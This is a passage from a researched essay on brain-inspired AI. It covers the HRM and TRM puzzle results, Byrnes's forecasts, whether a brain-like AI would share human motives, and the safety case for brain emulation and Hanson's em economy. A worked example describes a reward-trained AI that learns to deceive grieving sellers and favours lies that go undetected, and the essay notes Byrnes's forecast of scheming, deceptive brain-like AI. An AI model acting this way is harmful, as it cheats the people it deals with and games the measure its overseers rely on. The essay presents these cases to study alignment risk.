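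ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles, published its own analysis in August 2025. On puzzles it keeps private, HRM scored 32%, which is still impressive for such a small model. ARC Prize then changed one part at a time and found that the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed much less than the repeated tries. Replacing the hierarchy's two modules with an ordinary transformer of about the same size lowered the score on the public puzzles from 39% to about 36%. Training the model without repeated tries lowered it to 19%.

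ARC Prize also found that HRM relied heavily on having trained on the example grids from the puzzles it would later face. The rules allow this, because solvers may look at the examples, and HRM didn't see the answers. But each puzzle had its own label, and HRM couldn't attempt a puzzle whose label it hadn't trained on, so it would need more training before starting a new puzzle, which a person could start immediately. When ARC Prize trained it only on examples from the test puzzles, it still scored 31%, so it had learned fairly little from the other puzzles that it could apply to these.

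In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, published a simpler version called the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM. She dropped the biological explanation and replaced the two modules with one small network that keeps a draft answer and some working notes. It updates the notes several times, improves the draft, and repeats.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 5 to 7 million |
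| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, public puzzles | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Hard sudokus | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |

She also put HRM's features back into TRM to see what each one did. Using two separate networks instead of one lowered TRM's sudoku score from 87.4% to 82.4%. Using HRM's learning shortcut lowered it from 87.4% to 56.5%, about the same as HRM's score. So most of the improvement on sudokus came from full backpropagation, the less brain-like method.

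Thinking about the brain may have helped Wang's team find a good design, since both models depend on running a small network many times. But the theory of the brain behind HRM doesn't explain why it worked, so HRM's scores aren't evidence for the theory. Neither model rivals language models in general, because each has to be trained separately for each kind of puzzle and can do nothing else. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1, at about $12 a puzzle.

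### Byrnes's forecast

Steven Byrnes expects a much bigger breakthrough than HRM. He thinks human intelligence comes mostly from one fairly simple learning algorithm in the cortex. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he forecasts that superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) will use something like this algorithm, and that language models will never become superintelligent.

Byrnes points out that people have started companies, developed new sciences and gone to the Moon without anyone having to redesign the brain for each project. Someone learning to pilot an unfamiliar robot by remote control gets better within hours. But he argues that language models need engineers to supply data and training for each new kind of work. To pass his test for AGI, a system would have to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no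 human help.

He takes the cortex as proof that a suitable algorithm exists, though nobody yet knows how that algorithm works. Dozens of theories describe what the layers of the cortex do, but they contradict each other, and simulations based on them can't do anything useful. He argues that a simulation based on a correct and complete theory could do what people do.

His estimates differ greatly from those of most forecasters. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. He thinks turning a seemingly irrelevant system into a superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. He says this will probably happen in 5 to 25 years.

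Much of Byrnes's argument for these numbers is unpublished. In *Foom & Doom 1* he states that language models won't reach superintelligence but declines to argue for it there, and he has said he doesn't plan to publish a full case. He also withholds some of his ideas because he thinks revealing them could help people build the dangerous kind of AI. That is a respectable reason, but it leaves readers unable to evaluate that part of his argument.

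Language models have improved a great deal since he made the forecast. In an interview in February 2026, he said he hadn't installed the new coding agents, which write and run whole programs, but believed the people who were impressed by them. He admitted that, if forced to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated how capable they would become, but he still held to his main forecast. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating what people have written, and struggle more as they get further from it. He doesn't think millions of them sealed in a box for thousands of years would invent science and build on it, as people did.

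In June 2026 he said he regretted having written that language models might "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better at chess, and nobody expects them to take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things while always being bad at others that matter. The new claim describes his view better, but it is harder to refute because almost any improvement could be one that it allows for.

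Byrnes is a research fellow at Astera, an institute that is investing heavily in the kind of AI he predicts. That is a possible conflict of interest, but he held much the same view of the cortex in 2020, before he worked there. He desperately hopes that people trying to build such AI keep failing until someone has a better plan for making it safe, because he expects it to be more dangerous than language models. McCaleb says Astera's work will make AI safer. Byrnes complained in *Foom & Doom 1* that nearly everyone he could think of who was trying to replace language models made similar claims.

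### Can a language model learn linear algebra?

In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes makes one part of his case against language models more precise by proposing a test. Someone would train a language model on text from which all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, had been removed. They would then give the model linear algebra textbooks to read, without changing its weights, and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

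His reason is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can carry its conclusions back to the early ones only by writing them down. For example, to understand an eigenvector (a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning), the model must first understand matrices and how to multiply them. If all these ideas are new, it has to work through them in order, within those layers, every time it produces a word. A student also struggles on her first day, but after a month her brain has changed and the textbook makes sense.

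Another commenter replies that a model can write explanations for itself as it works, which lets it take as many steps as it needs. Byrnes answers that these notes only add to the textbook, and the model will understand them no better than the rest. The commenter thinks training could teach a model to write explanations that its early layers can use quickly, but agrees that current models would fail the test. The commenter also doubts that automating AI research requires inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

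Byrnes has identified a real limit, but his claim that no text could get around it is very strong, since a good explanation can make a difficult idea much quicker to grasp. Developers could also let the weights change by training the model on its own conclusions. Byrnes expects such a model to lock in its mistakes and gradually get worse. That seems a serious danger in fields such as history or business strategy, where errors can go unnoticed for years. The danger is smaller in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof before developers train the model on it.

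### Would someone have found it already?

A common objection to Byrnes is that if a far better kind of AI existed, somebody would have found it, given how much money it would make. He concedes that simple, very profitable inventions rarely go unnoticed for years, but he gives examples that did, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more of its wood where players usually hit the ball. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that may have a short proof, though nobody has found one despite a million-dollar prize.

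The Riemann hypothesis is the better comparison, because many people have looked for the brain's learning algorithm, while few were looking for a better suitcase. Byrnes says they have spent decades and billions of dollars on the search. The algorithm may still exist, but their failure to find it makes it less likely that someone will find it soon. It also counts against his view that little work remains, unless, as he believes, almost all the difficulty lies in the first step.

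Others dispute the argument from the cortex. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* points out that biological networks are very strange and can't use backpropagation in the usual way. If so, the cortex's algorithm may suit cells but have no great advantage on a chip. Another reply accepts that a new algorithm might exist but argues that companies would combine it with the imitation learning used in language models. A brain-like system also trained on internet text should outperform one that wasn't, so the shift away from language models might be gradual.

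Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new approach, and denies that this puts it far off. He estimates how long the next breakthrough will take using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

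T / (T + t)

The transformer appeared nine years ago. Setting t to 3 gives 9/12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance of something equally important within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the same calculation gives a 25% chance of something as important as deep learning within about five years.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If T is the time people have spent trying to turn the cortex into software, and we count from when Hawkins and George founded Numenta 21 years ago, the 25% point is seven years away. If we count from when McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the neuron 83 years ago, it is about 28 years away. Alexander's estimate is reasonable for a new idea of any kind, but it is little help in judging one that comes from the brain.

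Alexander also thinks a new approach would matter less than Byrnes expects. He thinks the big companies have no reason to risk switching while language models keep improving with scale. If the models stop improving, he expects the companies to try alternatives researchers have already proposed, find one that works, and continue from where they left off with the computers they already own. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people could train the new kind of AI on ordinary hardware, which would make the big companies' computers much less of an advantage.

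Language models might also find the new approach themselves. Marcus reports in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman, of OpenAI, expects another improvement as large as the transformer was over LSTMs, the language networks that came before it, and recommends using AI to help look for it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build that ability. By autumn 2026 he was arguing that AI research is a lot like mathematics and that AI will soon be as good at it as at mathematics. Byrnes still expects people to do most of the work, but says it makes little difference to his own research who finds the new approach.

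### Evidence that would change minds

Some predictions about language models are specific enough to test. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. A strong demonstration would be a model that worked at one company for a year and was then much better at the job than a fresh copy given the same notes. If 2026 ends with nothing like this, Douglas was wrong about the date, but Byrnes would look right only after several more such years.

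| Test | Would support Byrnes | Would count against him |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra, removed from the training data | The model can't build on the textbooks | It answers new, difficult questions |
| Research mathematics | Models keep using ideas that people invented | Mathematicians adopt useful new concepts from them |
| An unfamiliar robot body | A month's practice barely helps without special training | The model gets steadily better at controlling it |
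| Business | Companies still need people to keep projects on track | A model builds a billion-dollar company alone |

Nobody has run the linear algebra test, and it would be hard to do well. Physics, statistics and computer science all use linear algebra, so removing it would take out so much text that a model might fail for that reason alone. Researchers would need a second model that had lost an equal amount of other mathematics, to see whether it did better on the same questions. In the same discussion, Byrnes says mathematicians seem to agree that language models haven't produced useful new concepts. The mathematics test is already possible, because mathematicians can look for such concepts in the proofs OpenAI released in October.

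The most convincing result for brain-based AI would be a design that learned many different skills from less data or computing than a transformer needs, and kept improving as it grew. Researchers would then have to replace the brain-inspired part with an ordinary component, as ARC Prize did with HRM, and find that the advantage disappeared. Astera could look for such a result in small models long before it had a model that could rival a commercial chatbot.

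Byrnes doesn't expect such an early sign. He compares today's language models to an aeroplane and the next kind of AI to a rocket, and points out that inventing a heat-resistant tile for the rocket doesn't improve the aeroplane. By this reasoning, a crucial part of the new AI might look useless until someone builds the rest. That is possible, but it means several years without a useful result from Astera would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

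## Would an AI built like a brain have human motives?

If a design based on the cortex overtook language models, its makers might expect it to want roughly what people want, because everyone they have met who could found a company or prove a theorem had human feelings.

### Why we expect machines to be like us

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this experience misleads us. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he argues that we predict other people by consulting our own brains, which works because their brains are similar, but that we also do this with things that have no such brain. His example is Agent Smith, a program in the film *The Matrix*. Smith stays calm until he tells a prisoner how much humans disgust him, and then his face shows disgust as a person's would.

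People attribute human traits to nonhuman minds without noticing. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, people who said that God could attend to many things at once still retold stories as if he had to finish answering one prayer before starting the next.

Yudkowsky also argues that human minds are so alike because complicated machinery has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. Suppose a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, each carried by one person in ten. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in ten billion will have all ten, and natural selection can't improve something that almost nobody has. Engineers don't have this constraint. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky pictures a map of every possible mind, on which all humans fit into one tiny dot, and warns against saying anything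 about what all AIs will do. A trillion bits can specify about 2 to the power of a trillion designs, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

This is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent being would value fairness, say, but we can't use it to predict which minds people will build. Almost every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, yet we can predict a fair amount about next year's novels because people write them for other people to read. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* draws the more modest conclusion that the answer to most questions about AI depends on the exact design.

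An engineer who copies the brain's principles is trying to build a mind similar to a human one. To know whether that mind would have human motives, we need to know which part of the brain produces them.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes believes that the part of the brain engineers most want to copy is different from the part that makes us care about each other. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain according to whether each region "learns from scratch", meaning that it starts out producing useless signals and becomes useful only through experience. He calls the regions that do this the Learning Subsystem, and thinks they make up more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum.

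The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It contains instructions that had to come from evolution, such as which muscles to contract to vomit and what to do when the body is short of food. It also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning part. In Byrnes's simplified example, a human brainstem rewards the cortex for gaining social status, while a squirrel's rewards it for burying nuts. The two cortexes may learn in much the same way, even though the animals turn out very different.

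He also explains why evolution couldn't put instincts in the cortex. Mice are born with a circuit that makes them run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird about to catch them. The mouse's visual cortex might learn to recognise birds too, but which of its neurons will do so isn't fixed in advance, so the genome can't connect those neurons to the legs. The brainstem therefore needs its own, cruder visual system. For the same reason, the brainstem has no direct access to ideas such as debt or popularity, which the cortex has to learn.

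An example shows how much the reward matters. Suppose a furniture dealer uses an AI to buy from people who are clearing out a dead relative's house. The AI can make a fair offer, which brings a profit of £40, or say that a valuable table is worthless, which brings £100 but upsets the seller when she finds out. It starts with an estimated reward of 0 for each tactic, and after each try it moves that tactic's estimate halfway towards the reward it received. One version gets a reward equal to the profit in pounds. For the other, the dealer subtracts 80 whenever the seller is upset, so a lie gets a reward of only 20.

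| Reward | Estimate for fair offers after three tries | Estimate for lying after three tries | What the AI then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 35 | 87.5 | Lying |
| Profit, minus 80 if the seller is upset | 35 | 17.5 | Fair offers |

Both versions use the same learning rule, but after six sales one has become a swindler and the other hasn't. The swindler may understand people just as well, because it would profit from learning when a grieving daughter is likely to become suspicious.

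The second version isn't really honest either. If it discovers a lie that sellers never detect, it can earn the full 100, and it will learn to prefer that lie. The dealer wanted an AI that cared about the sellers, but he could only measure whether they looked upset.

### Why a developer might leave out kindness

Byrnes sorts the things a developer might put into an AI's steering part into three groups.

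| What goes in | Examples | Would developers include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever general intelligence requires | Curiosity, and perhaps a drive to attend to people and language | Yes, or the AI wouldn't work |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, loyalty, hunger, fear of spiders | Only if someone works out how they operate and persuades developers to add them |
| Drives that no animal has | Increasing a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes, because they are easy to write and useful at first |

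He puts compassion in the second group because some people seem to manage without the usual version of it. He says he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and language and carried out elaborate plans. They could answer questions about what was honourable, but the answers didn't motivate them. He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and SM, a woman who has lost her amygdala. All these people are generally intelligent, but their social instincts differ greatly.

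The existence of sociopaths shows that general intelligence doesn't require the typical set of social instincts, but it may still require some. Byrnes thinks sociopaths do have some, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. Newborn babies turn towards faces and speech, and without something similar an AI might never bother to learn language. But a drive to pay attention to people wouldn't by itself make an AI treat them well, and Byrnes thinks developers could switch that drive off once the AI knows enough to see why people are worth studying.

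A developer in a hurry would therefore copy the learning part of the brain, add curiosity, and reward the AI for whatever the company wants. Byrnes expects that rewarding an AI for increasing a bank balance would work well until the AI was clever enough to borrow the money or hack into the bank. He thinks brain-like AI would have such motives by default, even though most of its design would come from the human brain.

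Developers have a commercial reason to add something like kindness, since few customers want to deal with a swindler. But customers see only behaviour, so companies have a stronger incentive to reward the appearance of kindness, as the furniture dealer did.

Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in roughly the same way but draws the opposite conclusion about safety. As Byrnes paraphrases him, a cortex alone has no goals and is no more dangerous than a map on a table, while greed and the urge to survive come from older parts of the brain that Hawkins doesn't plan to copy. Byrnes replies that nobody will build an AGI from a cortex alone, because it wouldn't do anything, so the AGI's safety depends on what developers attach to the cortex. He also thinks Hawkins is wrong to place our nobler motives in the cortex, because if the cortex has no goals, the wish to understand the universe must come from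 the steering part, as hunger does.

### Does the brain really divide this way?

Byrnes said in a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, that he made up the names for the two parts, but the idea behind them has some experimental support. In 1994 Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported that rats whose cortex had been removed soon after birth still play-fought, so at least one social drive can work without the cortex. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes matches with the steering part.

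He also compares how much of the brain the telencephalon, which includes most of the learning part, takes up in different animals. It makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots and 22% in frogs. This suggests that flexible intelligence needs a lot of learning machinery, but it doesn't show that the machinery starts out blank.

Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the learning part of the brain, but evolution seems to have specified some of the connections in one region of it in advance. In 2014, Cory Root and colleagues found that mice need a pathway into that region for their inborn reactions to certain smells. When the researchers used light to switch on neurons there that had responded to such a smell, the mice behaved as though they were smelling it.

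Byrnes agrees that the "triune brain" theory, which his scheme may also remind readers of, is rubbish. That theory, popular in the 1970s and now discredited, held that evolution stacked a mammal brain and then a human one on top of a reptile's. Byrnes says instead that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both his parts half a billion years ago, and that both have grown more elaborate since.

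Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work a remarkable synthesis. Its author was already sympathetic to the idea, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training goals into the brain, so the praise isn't independent evidence for it.

The argument about motives can hold even if the boundary isn't exactly where Byrnes draws it. If the amygdala contains some of our drives, a developer can leave those out as well. The argument could fail if the cortex can learn well only with detailed guidance from the same circuits that make us social. Developers would then have to copy those circuits to get intelligence at all, and some human motives might come with them. The range of social instincts among intelligent people makes this less likely, but nobody has tested it by building a working cortex.

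### Byrnes's two options

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two ways to give brain-like AI acceptable motives. With "controlled AGI", developers choose what the AI should try to do, such as designing a solar cell without causing a disaster, and use rewards and other tools to make it want to do that. With "social-instinct AGI", they work out how the steering part of the human brain produces compassion and fairness, and build something similar into the AI. Developers wouldn't know exactly what the AI would want, but they would know that similar drives often make people behave well.

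He is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts, because humans show that such instincts can work, while nothing in nature shows that anyone can build a controlled AGI. He wants researchers to pursue both approaches and thinks a developer might use both in one system.

Developers wouldn't have to copy human nature exactly. Byrnes thinks the circuit that makes us enjoy an enemy's misfortune is separate from the one that makes us feel for a friend, so developers might weaken the first and strengthen the second. He expects side effects, and some good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. However, any such change, or any mistake in the copying, makes human behaviour a weaker guide to the AI's. We could predict an AI by looking at people if it were within the normal human range in every respect, but Byrnes says no AI will be. It won't grow up in a human body, it may have ten times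 as many neurons as a person, and researchers will probably understand only some of the relevant circuits. They have no detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce a conscience, and they would need one to predict such an AI.

Some people suggest bringing the AI up in a loving family instead. Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees this way, and that the animals sometimes tear off someone's limbs. A good upbringing works on children because they are born with a brain that responds to it. *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues that Byrnes largely agrees with, proposes raising the AI in a family only after researchers have installed human social instincts.

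Even then, a brain-like AI might not keep the values it was raised with, because it would go on learning after it was deployed, much as grown children drop some of their parents' habits after moving away. Byrnes also expects competition to favour selfish AIs over generous ones, so a company that gave its AI the right instincts could still lose to one that hadn't tried.

### What could change an emulated person?

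A faithful copy of a particular person's brain would include both of the parts Byrnes describes, along with everything that person had learned. The copy would have the person's own motives, even if nobody understood how compassion works.

Keeping those motives would be harder. Slightly wrong rules of plasticity could gradually change her personality and, according to the 2026 memo on brain emulation, might also push the model into states that no living brain can enter. Eth expects minor mistakes to be tolerable because the brain is resilient. But that resilience applies more to moment-to-moment thinking, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still talk and reason, than to learning and mood, which small doses of a drug can alter.

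The emulation's owners, or the emulation herself, might also edit her. Eth thinks emulations would try to avoid becoming people they didn't want to be, though each change would carry some risk. The memo's author is more worried, because making someone much more intelligent would be a far bigger change than giving them a pill.

Copying an emulated person would raise problems no human has faced. If a company started ten copies of an accountant on Monday, all ten would remember marrying the same man. Each might have an ordinary wish to stay alive, but that wouldn't settle whether to mind being deleted on Friday while the other nine carried on. Their motives would still be human, but those motives evolved in people who couldn't be copied, so we couldn't rely on normal human behavior to predict what the copies would do.

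Emulations might also be isolated. Eth reports Hanson's estimate that they could typically think about 1,000 times faster than we do. At that speed, an hour's wait for a reply from someone outside would feel like six weeks, and prisoners in solitary confinement often deteriorate in less time than that. According to the memo, current hardware would limit an emulation to about five times human speed, so the wait would feel like about five hours. Fast emulations could keep each other company, but their society would then have little contact with ours.

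### Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom considered brain-like AI the least safe of the three kinds. According to Eth, he had two reasons. Brain-like AI would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to give the values its makers chose. It would also lack the compassion and other safeguards that an emulation would inherit from the person whose brain it copies.

Eth agrees, and graphs expected safety against similarity to a human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, because more brain-like designs are messier, and is lowest for brain-like AI. It rises steeply very close to a complete human brain, because a copy would have human values, and is highest for emulation. The curve is Eth's opinion and isn't based on data, since nobody has built a brain-like AGI or a human emulation.

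The graph also shows similarity as a single quantity. If Byrnes is right, a developer could copy the parts of the brain that learn, about 90% of its volume, without the part that makes people kind. The result would be mostly similar to a human brain, but its motives might be further from ours than a chatbot's. Adding social instincts would change the design only slightly, but might matter more for safety than the rest of the design.

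Bostrom's first reason is weaker than it was in 2014, when it was easier to imagine de novo AI as a tidy program with goals written by its programmers. Today's language models get their motives, or whatever plays that role, from training, first on text that people wrote and then on rewards for the answers their developers prefer. Developers can train the same network to be a patient tutor or a rude comedian, so the architecture determines very little about its character. They also can't read a network's goals by inspecting it, so a brain-like AI might be no messier than today's language models.

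His second reason still applies, but it also counts against de novo AI, which doesn't inherit a person's compassion either. A language model can describe compassion fluently, but that doesn't show it has any, since the sociopaths Byrnes knew could do the same. Byrnes nevertheless agrees that brain-like AI would be worse. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that it will be much more prone to scheming and deception than current or future language models. Language models get much of their behaviour by imitating people, who are often decent, whereas he expects a brain-like AI to work out for itself what brings it rewards. This reason would be weaker if developers trained language models more heavily with rewards, or trained brain-like AI to imitate people first.

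### The safety case for emulation

Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, sets out an early version of the case for building emulations before other kinds of AGI. Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. She gives three ways in which it might help:

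- We already know a lot about human psychology, so we could choose suitable people to emulate and design institutions that give them good incentives.
- Many fast copies could keep watch on later AI systems that were less like people.
- Emulated researchers could do more thinking for each unit of computing power, so they could try to understand AGI instead of building it by brute force.

Eth adds that an emulation with bad motives would be less dangerous than an AI built from scratch with bad motives. Billions of beings with human-level intelligence already exist, and none of them has taken over the world. The brain's messiness would also make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly, so people would have more time to stop one that misbehaved. Emulations could also give a later AI much more feedback about human values than biological people would have time to give.

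Much of this depends on who gets copied. Eth expects the public to insist on ethical people at first, since few would want to hand such power to someone worse than themselves. But he concedes that profit would influence the choice more if Hanson is right that companies will copy whoever earns them the most. A company might want a hard-working lawyer with few scruples, and it could make a million copies of her.

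In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argue that much of the risk depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if people can protect their computers, but it is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if computing power is easy to steal. An emulation's good motives wouldn't solve this problem, because thieves could run a stolen copy of a kind person and threaten or edit her until she cooperated.

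Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slow computers would make its effects gradual. That advantage is probably gone, because computing power is now closer to being ready than brain scanning is.

The 2026 memo casts doubt on Salamon's second and third points. Its central estimate is that 1% of the world's AI chips would run only about 20 emulations at the end of 2026, at no more than a few times human speed. Twenty emulations couldn't supervise millions of AI systems, and running language models on the same chips would produce far more thinking. More chips or more efficient emulations would help, but they would probably help the AI systems too.

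The memo also questions whether an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Developers can inspect what happens inside a language model, and will have spent far more effort on designing and testing it than anyone could spend on one volunteer. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such strange conditions, and an imperfect one might behave as if drunk or insane.

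This is a fair challenge, but researchers could inspect an emulation too, since it would also be software. They could pause it, or test the same copy with a thousand temptations. They would also have a record of how a real person behaved over forty years, mostly when nobody was testing her, which no new AI can offer. That record would be reassuring if the emulation lived much as she had, but much less so if it could copy itself. Developers of other AI can start improving their tests now, and by Schons's estimate they have about twenty years before there is an emulated person to compare with.

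## If human brains could be emulated, would other designs displace them?

Suppose an accurate scan and the right learning rules produce an emulated accountant who can do her old job. Copies of people like her would do most of the world's thinking only if they were better value than any other system that could do the same work. Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* gives the fullest argument that they would be, at least for a while. "Em" is his term for a working emulation of a particular person's brain.

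### Why Hanson expected ems first

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went back to an AI conference and tried to estimate how far the field had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, put it at 5 to 10%, and a few colleagues who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. If progress continued at the same rate, the whole distance would take

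20 years / 10% = 200 years, or 20 years / 5% = 400 years.

He kept asking specialists the same question for another five years.

| Year | Specialist and field | Progress in twenty years | Was it speeding up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, reasoning by analogy | 5% | No |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, representing knowledge | 10% | No |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, language | 20% | Not recorded |
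| 2013 | Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | Past human level before the period began | Not recorded |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | Under 1% | Yes |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | Yes, in the last five years |

Hanson expected people to be able to emulate brains within about a century. He expected other AI to be less than halfway to human level when these emulations, or "ems", arrived. In a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, he describes slowly accumulating better software as one of the most conservative scenarios, and contrasts it with the hope that somebody will discover a grand theory.

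The extrapolation is fragile. AI Impacts notes that Hanson informally surveyed about 15 experts, and that a system might count as AGI while some subfields still lagged. The experts' answers imply about 372 years. Answers to a similar question in a larger 2016 survey imply 36 years, or 142 if we count only researchers with at least twenty years in their subfield.

Carl Shulman, who has written about both emulation and AI forecasting, raised a deeper problem. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in twenty years. If 372 years of progress at the old rate means 372 years of such growth, researchers would need

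1,000^(372/20) ≈ 10⁵⁶

times as much computing power as they started with, which is vastly more than evolution could have used to produce us. So the experts' percentages can't sensibly be added up this way, and the last part of the distance probably takes much less time than the first. Evolution had used more than 99% of its time before chimpanzees appeared, but few people would have said that a chimpanzee was 99% of the way to human ability.

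### Copies, wages and a very short era

Suppose the hardware for an em rents for $10 an hour, and clients pay $200 an hour for a good tax lawyer. The owner of an em tax lawyer makes $190 an hour, so he makes another copy, and so do his rivals. They can do this as quickly as copying a file, whereas a human lawyer takes decades to raise and train. The extra lawyers push fees down and hardware rents up, until an em's wage barely covers the cost of running it. Biological lawyers can't live on that wage, so Hanson expects people to live on their investments in the em economy.

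In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans and would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Many would be "spurs", copies that last a few hours, do one job, and then end or retire. Longer-lasting ems would work for perhaps a century of their own time before retiring to a slower speed.

Hanson thinks this economy might double every month, which would multiply output by 4,096 in a year. Ours takes about fifteen years to double. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence that such an extraordinary claim needs. Hanson reasons that when factories can make workers, the economy can grow as fast as the factories can reproduce themselves. That makes sense, but a modern chip factory takes years to build, so monthly doubling would require radical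 advances in construction as well as in brain scanning.

Even in Hanson's scenario, ems dominate only briefly by our calendar. If other AI would take three centuries to reach human level in an economy that doubles every fifteen years, it needs twenty doublings. If ems arrive when other AI is halfway there, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months in an em economy that doubles monthly. Hanson later argued that about half of the em economy's growth would come from making more ems, so the same amount of innovation would take twenty doublings instead of ten. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those twenty months as almost 1,700 years. Hanson told MIT IDE that the era may last only a year or two, and that he doesn't know what comes after it.

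### Why brain software might be hard to beat

Hanson's argument that ems would last even that long depends partly on how brains are organised. Programmers normally divide a large program into modules and keep memory separate from processing, which makes the program quicker to write. But programs tend to "rot", becoming more fragile and harder to change each time programmers adapt them to new conditions. In a brain, according to *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, connections are dense everywhere and learning isn't separate from doing. Hanson concludes that brain software is exceptionally well integrated, and that matching it at what it does best would take unrealistically large investments for a long time.

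Ems would be hard to improve for the same reason. Brains are so complex and poorly understood that *The Age of Em* assumes nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks.

He also thinks computers have been taking work from people largely because chips keep improving and brains don't. Ems would run on chips too, so they might win back jobs that people had lost to software. An old technology can also survive for a long time if people use it in many circumstances. Steel has replaced wood in many structures, but builders still use plenty of wood. Mental work is at least as varied as building, so ems might keep part of it even after other AI became better at most of it.

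In the book, Hanson gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future. He later raised this to 80% and offered to bet on it at even odds. He made the claim easier to satisfy by requiring only that ems earn a substantial share of world income, perhaps as little as 10%, and only after an em was as cheap as the median human worker.

### What has happened to the premises

The premise that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived has fared worst. Researchers still haven't emulated a worm, while language models write working software and have begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Specialists told Hanson that language research had come 10 or 20% of the way to human level, but the field changed almost completely within a decade. The estimate for robotic grasping has held up much better.

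Hanson saw little sign of this in 2019. He told AI Impacts that the AI boom looked like earlier ones and that most innovation consists of many small improvements, so people had good reason to think human-level AI wasn't, say, five years away. Seven years later, experts still change their minds quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, he tried newer ones and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

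Hanson was partly right about how innovation happens. No single team found a secret that put it far ahead, and several companies now have similar models that they have improved gradually. But he expected human-level AI to be built up from many specialised tools, whereas a single kind of network now translates, summarises, writes code and proves theorems. If one rival design can do most kinds of mental work, the variety of that work does much less to protect emulations from being displaced.

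His comparison between brains and programs is also much less convincing now. Language models are trained, not written by hand as collections of modules. Like brains, they are densely connected and store their knowledge in the same machinery that uses it. When a model goes out of date, its developers can train a new one instead of patching the old one for thirty years.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to Hanson's method of forecasting, in which he expects the next era of economic growth to resemble earlier ones. It argues that science advances by explaining mechanisms, and that we learn little from how similar two periods look. This is too dismissive of trends, which are often the best evidence available when nobody understands the mechanism. In this case, though, people who looked at the mechanism and asked what larger networks could learn from more text made better forecasts than people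 who extrapolated from the previous twenty years.

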